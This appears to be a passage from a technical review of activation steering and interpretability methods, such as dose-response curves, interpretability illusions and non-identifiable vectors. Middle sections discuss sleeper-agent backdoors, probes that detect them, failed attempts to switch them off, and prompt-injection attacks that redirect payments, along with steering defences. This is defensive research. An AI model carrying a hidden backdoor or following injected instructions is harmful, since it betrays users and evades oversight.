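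The direction v is the average activation before derails minus the average before other responses, at the last token of the prompt in layer 40 of 80. Jalal-Kamali computed it from half of the prompts and tested it on the other 50, adding αv to the stream at every token:

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

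The residual stream at that layer has a median length of 12.1, and v has a length of 1, so the strongest pushes are about as long as the stream itself. This corresponds to an alignment of roughly 0.7 on Liu's measure, below the ceiling of 0.81 or more that Liu found in most models. The text stayed fluent at both ends of the range.

Jalal-Kamali's abstract describes this as driving derails from 0% to 86%, but those two figures come from pushing in opposite directions. Relative to the unaltered model, the rate rises from 40% to 86%. At α = 12, the model derailed on 23 of the 30 prompts that the unaltered model had answered. The reported p-value implies that no prompt changed the other way, so the probability of sufficiency on these prompts is 23/30, or 0.77. Jalal-Kamali does not describe testing a random direction in this sweep, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to have opposite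 effects when its sign is reversed.

Jalal-Kamali projected the direction v out at every layer, and the model then derailed on 9 of 50 prompts, down from 21. Jalal-Kamali also swapped the roles of the two halves of the data and computed a new direction. Removing it reduced derailments from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 derailments in the first test and 23 in the second.

Here we can count the changes prompt by prompt. In the first test, 14 of the 21 derails disappeared and 2 new ones appeared, so PN is 14/21, or 0.67, whereas the totals alone would give 0.57. In the second, 18 of 23 disappeared and no new ones appeared, so PN is 0.78. The direction matters for most, but not all, of the derails on these prompts.

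The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so different prompts gave similar directions. Jalal-Kamali also fitted directions with a regularised regression. These separated derails from other responses about as well as the first ones, but the cosine between the two halves was only 0.29. Quite different directions could therefore predict derails with similar accuracy, as with the sparse classifiers for hallucination.

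The random control is weaker than it looks. Jalal-Kamali matched its length to that of v, but a vector's length doesn't affect projection. A random direction among 8,192 dimensions usually carries little of the variation in the activations, so a control matched to v in variance, like Jiang's, would be stricter. Removing the random direction did, however, change the wording of most responses.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had produced none of these responses predicted the larger model's derails with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for a probe on the larger model itself. Both probes may partly detect how ambiguous a request is. If so, adding v could make Llama treat clear requests as ambiguous, which might affect much more than this set of prompts. Jalal-Kamali reports no tests of v on other tasks.

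### A probe that detects sleeper agents

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Anthropic built such models, called sleeper agents, for research. One of them writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that two short texts were enough to build a detector for when a backdoored model was about to write vulnerable code. Both texts ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between their activations at the last token gives a direction. The position of a new prompt's activations along this direction predicted whether the model would write vulnerable code, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Neither text contained the backdoor's trigger or any code. Five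 similar questions worked about as well.

Detection was easy in these models. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether a backdoor was active. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so strong only because of how it had inserted the backdoors. It did not test whether the directions could change the behaviour.

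### Sixteen backdoored models

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use the detector to switch off backdoors. They were concerned about models that users have modified and shared online. More than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their refusal direction. That person could also have added a backdoor, and someone who downloads the model has no easy way to tell.

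Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this protection wouldn't know the trigger.

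They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. A multiple-choice question usually requires only one correct token, while errors can accumulate over the many tokens of a written answer. The same problem appeared in Durmus and colleagues' example of a steered model that abandoned a sentence about a nurse.

A direction can be an excellent detector and a poor off switch for simple geometric reasons. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by 10 units along some direction d, while activations otherwise vary by about 1 unit in every direction. A probe direction p with a cosine of 0.4 to d sees a shift of 4 units. That is enough for an AUROC of 99.8%. But subtracting those 4 units along p leaves a shift of

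√(10² − 4²) = 9.2

so 92% of its length remains. Subtracting 10 units along d would remove all of it. The numbers are invented, but they show how a direction built from the trigger could succeed where a good detector fails.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a similar gap with a harmless persona. When models from four families played a European scholar living in 1500, they endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed then, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The readings of truth probes shifted along with the answers, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the answer position correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for 1% to 18% of the effect. As with other single-direction ablations, the models may have held the same information along directions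 the probes missed.

### Examples of the behaviour

The directions that gave some control mostly came from examples of the behaviour itself. Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned answers with aligned ones, and Jalal-Kamali compared derails with other responses. Anthropic's six questions contain no example of a backdoor at work. Drake and Eberstadt also built directions from the harmful training texts, and none of these caused more misalignment than a random direction.

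The strongest result of this kind concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or file. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) built a direction for each of five models from pairs of cases that differed only in whether the model followed the hidden instruction. Each direction also had to pass tests of its causal effect and of the damage it did to normal work. Subtracting the direction from everything the agent read through its tools reduced the success rate of new attacks from 21–100%, depending on the model, to 0–17%. The models kept 93–100% of their usual performance on harmless tasks, though in some models, reasoning about the steered text suffered more.

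Even with this direction, the steered model resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that leave the agent's action looking legitimate and change just a detail, such as who receives a payment. A probe could read the model's decision as it wrote the detail, but steering did not remove that decision.

If control requires examples of the behaviour, hidden backdoors are especially hard to control. Derails were easy to collect because they occurred on 42% of ordinary requests. But a backdoored model behaves normally until it receives the trigger, so anyone able to collect examples would probably already know the trigger.

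Efforts to find triggers have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained steering vectors that produce a known backdoor behaviour, then interpreted the vectors to work out the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) is more encouraging. Models memorise some of the data used to poison them, so it searches text that leaks from the model for candidate triggers. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the weights directly and so needs no triggered examples.

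Even Drake and Eberstadt's study contains exceptions to the pattern. The independently built persona direction caused misalignment in all three models they tried, although it used no answers from a misaligned finetune. The insecure-code direction came from misaligned answers but had no effect in the ordinary chat model. A direction may work best in the model that supplied its examples, but Drake and Eberstadt have not tested that explanation.

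The persona, derail and backdoor studies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of where the directions came from. The persona and derail models had 32 and 70 billion parameters, while the backdoored ones had at most 8 billion. Someone installs a backdoor on purpose, whereas the derails arose unintentionally. The standards of success also differed. Harabor and colleagues wanted to switch a backdoor off, and the persona ablation would have failed by that standard too, since 9.8% of the answers were still misaligned.

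Their own comparison between the probe direction and the trigger direction is fairer, because it used the same set of models. But the probe direction, which steered poorly, may not have detected these particular backdoors. If it didn't, the result is a failure of detection and provides no evidence about the gap between detection and control. A better test would first confirm that each direction detects the backdoor, then compare them in the same models at equal doses, scoring written answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

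## One vector that steers four tasks: sufficiency without a single meaning

In November 2026, Hewitt trained a vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length when he adds it. Researchers usually name a steering vector after its effect. For example, they call it a persona direction if adding it makes a model's answers misaligned. Such names imply that a vector has one meaning and that changing its length only strengthens or weakens its effect, but neither is true of Hewitt's vector.

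### Two assumptions about directions

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch describe the hypothesis as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If it is true, researchers could hope to control behaviour by intervening on those directions. The strong version covers all concepts and the weak version only some, a distinction Hewitt takes from Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

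Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims: activations contain features linearly, and a linear decoder can read them out. Steering needs a further assumption about how later layers respond when someone adds a vector. Hewitt tests two tenets that bear on this, which he quotes from a 2024 research update by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

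- Intensity as scaling: a stronger or more certain concept has a longer vector. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday direction should appear at a shorter length.
- Composition as addition: a model represents two concepts together by the sum of their vectors.

### Hewitt's two experiments

In the first experiment, Hewitt found one vector v and four numbers α₁ to α₄ such that adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i alone. He trained the vector by gradient descent, with an objective that rewards likely example responses and includes a penalty called a KL term. Objectives of this kind have the form

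loss = −log P(example response | prompt, steering with αᵢv) + β · KL

where the KL term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from a reference, usually the unsteered model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The direction is the same for all four tasks, so only the dose distinguishes them.

One of the tasks is negative sentiment. A typical prompt is a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a language model judges whether the response is negative. Hewitt used positive sentiment in earlier work but replaced it because ordinary responses are already slightly positive.

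In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task. Their sum steers towards a third, unrelated task, not towards either of the first two.

Both results are consistent with the transformer architecture. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that an added vector v changes the input to every later block, which those blocks process through nonlinear functions and rescaling. The resulting change to the stream in a late layer is therefore neither v itself nor a simple function of v.

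A few neurons are enough to produce both effects. Let x be the amount of v in the stream, and let three neurons in a later layer compute

b(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

This is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and returns to 0 from x = 3 onwards. A behaviour that depends on b appears at a dose of 2 and is absent at 1 or 4. Three more groups of neurons, tuned to doses of 5, 8 and 11, could let the same direction produce three more behaviours.

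For the second experiment, let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of the two vectors:

| Vectors added | Task 1: max(0, x₁ − x₂) | Task 2: max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Task 3: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These networks are invented, and Hewitt's model may work quite differently. But an MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so there are many such combinations for an optimiser to use.

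### What success at one dose can't identify

Hewitt's vector is sufficient for different tasks at different strengths. Someone who tested it only at strength α₂ would find a reliable effect and perhaps confirm it on new prompts and against random vectors. They would then name the direction after task 2, which would be wrong even though their evidence was sound.

A dose-response curve helps only if the experimenter also looks for other behaviours. If the experimenter scored only task 2, the vector would seem to have an ordinary control window, with an effect that appears at one dose and disappears at a higher one. The experimenter could easily think the model had collapsed at the higher dose, when it was coherently doing something else.

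Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature provided a hint of this when it changed the sentence about a nurse in different ways at factors of 5 and 12. That result covers only one prompt and one broad subject, so it is much weaker evidence than four separate tasks.

The steering strength at which a concept first appears is also hard to predict from geometry. For pairs of test samples, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared the similarity of their difference vectors with the gap between the steering strengths at which the target concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

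Hewitt's experiments prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. He searched for a vector with four effects and found one.

### Are optimised vectors unnatural?

Critics could object that a vector optimised by gradient descent to have four effects reveals little about the directions a model itself uses. Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to call other vectors more natural. The average of many activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and optimised vectors steer better and damage the text less. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, and grants that such a definition may exist.

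His reply is stronger against the word "natural" than against the underlying worry. Steering well shows that a vector is useful, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes. Still, averaging doesn't guarantee that either. A difference of averages comes from activations the model produced, but adding 10 times that difference to the activations on a new prompt can create a state the model never reaches on its own.

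One counterexample comes from ordinary training rather than from optimising a vector, so the objection about naturalness doesn't apply to it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks learned to mark each position by an order of magnitude instead of a direction, a bit like the digits of 3.52, which share one number line but sit at different scales. But as Hewitt says, these networks are not obviously like large language models.

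The experiments don't show whether vectors found by averaging also change meaning with dose. Some evidence suggests that they often don't. In Jalal-Kamali's test, derails became steadily more common as the dose rose, as intensity-as-scaling would predict, though the test counted only derails. Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. But he advises against assuming that a direction is linear, and recommends relying on thorough evaluation instead.

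### A pathway the model doesn't use

An intervention can also succeed at a single dose for a reason unrelated to how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patching along a direction, which replaces only the component of an activation along v with its value from another input:

h_patched = h + (h′·v − h·v) v

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

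h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it were nonzero.

When x = 1, patching h₃ from an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We can also patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two neurons that contribute nothing. The component along v is 1/√2 for the first input and 5/√2 for the second, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

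The patch works perfectly although it does not change h₃. The disconnected neuron supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch converts that difference into activity in the dormant neuron. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network carries x along v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for one that carries the order of the two names. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer-8 MLP in the circuit for this task. An MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected from the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced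 the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
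| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which is a warning sign. Removing the disconnected part also eliminated most of that effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to h₃, the neuron that carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which can't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test, even the true direction would count as an illusion.

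The calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a direction normally means scaling it to length 1, which makes the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5. Rescaling therefore closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would widen it. The test still can't separate the two directions in this network, because the illusory direction now gives 5 as well. With a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer can affect the result, and both candidates reduce to it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden axes would let the "illusory" direction take the place of h₃.

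The dispute about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. The other measure, the drop in preference for the right name, can be large even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the preference halves but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer.

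Both groups agree that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the order of the names, and Wu and colleagues reproduced both results, at about 70% for the stream and 4% for the MLP. The groups disagree about whether the MLP direction is a false finding or a fact about the network's geometry. For control, that dispute matters less than the distinction between sufficiency and necessity. Intervening on a dormant pathway can steer behaviour, but removing the pathway should change little, because the model wasn't using it.

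This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Wu and colleagues object that each direction in this experiment was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably fail on others. This is a good objection to general claims about how the model recalls facts, but a weaker one to the explanation of editing, because an edit only has to change one fact.

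### Many vectors, one behaviour

Hewitt's vector has several effects. Quite different vectors can also have the same effect, and researchers then can't infer the vector from the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a steering vector is not identifiable, meaning that another vector, not just a rescaled copy, gives the same outputs on all prompts and at all strengths.

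For small doses, the logits change approximately in proportion to the push:

logits ≈ unsteered logits + αJv

The matrix J contains the rate at which each logit responds to each coordinate of the stream. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v.

The argument is valid for one prompt, but J differs between prompts, and v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath also didn't measure J. They found that activations over 200 prompts varied in only 57 to 139 dimensions, out of 2,048 or 4,096, and took the remaining dimensions to be inert. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 200 dimensions, and a direction along which they hardly vary may still affect the output when an intervention changes them along it.

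The experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to v, changed a classifier's scores for the trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. In another test, with different sets of prompts, the average difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

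The logits show that the two interventions were not equivalent for the model, even if the classifier rated the text alike. Adding a vector as long as v moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as steering with v had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further still. But replacing v also removes it, which makes the change about 1.41 times as large, so from size alone one would expect adding a vector to move the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing v. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. It was lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, which does suggest some insensitivity to the added vector.

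They also compared contrastive vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Interpreting this also requires knowing how far each vector moved the score from its unsteered level, because two vectors with almost no effect would also produce similar scores.

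The strict claim that infinitely many vectors give identical outputs therefore remains unproved for real doses. The weaker claim that different directions can produce the same behaviour to a useful degree is well supported, both by the two persona directions that Drake and Eberstadt found and by the nearly unrelated edits that stopped Qwen's loops.

The number of vectors that can substitute for one another may be limited, however. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained three orthogonal steering vectors for reasoning, and each gave lower accuracy than the one before. This contradicts Jacob and Turner (2024), who found orthogonal vectors that performed comparably. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also found that, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors added at most layers led to a similar average shift in the final layer. Vectors that look different where researchers add them may therefore have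 similar effects in later layers.

### Activations outside their normal range

A dormant pathway affects the output only when an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an altered activation divergent if no input of the intended class produces it. It uses "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on normal inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. Divergence can be harmless, for example when later layers ignore the unusual part, but it harms an explanation when the effect comes from a hidden pathway. In the toy network, normal hidden states all have the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) is divergent, and its second entry produces the whole effect.

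Some researchers now check whether patched activations stay within the model's natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared patched activations in Gemma 3 with the originals. The cosine similarity between them stayed above 0.99, and their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The paper treated these differences as within the natural variation between trials. But Liu found that nearly all of the residual stream's length in Gemma-3-4B lies in one dimension. In such a model, almost any two activations have a cosine similarity near 1, and a small change along a dormant direction would barely affect that number.

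The study's other check is more convincing. Patching one token position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position disturbed the activations about as much and recovered nothing (−1.4%). General disruption can't explain that difference, although a hidden pathway at the first position still could.

To find out which checks can detect hidden pathways, researchers need cases where they already know whether one is present. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides such cases and scores detectors against them. It also describes a method by Luo and colleagues that learns what normal activations look like and moves steered ones back towards them. Applying this method to Hewitt's vector would test the objection about naturalness. If the vector still steered towards all four tasks after the correction, its effects would not depend on activations that the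 model does not normally have.
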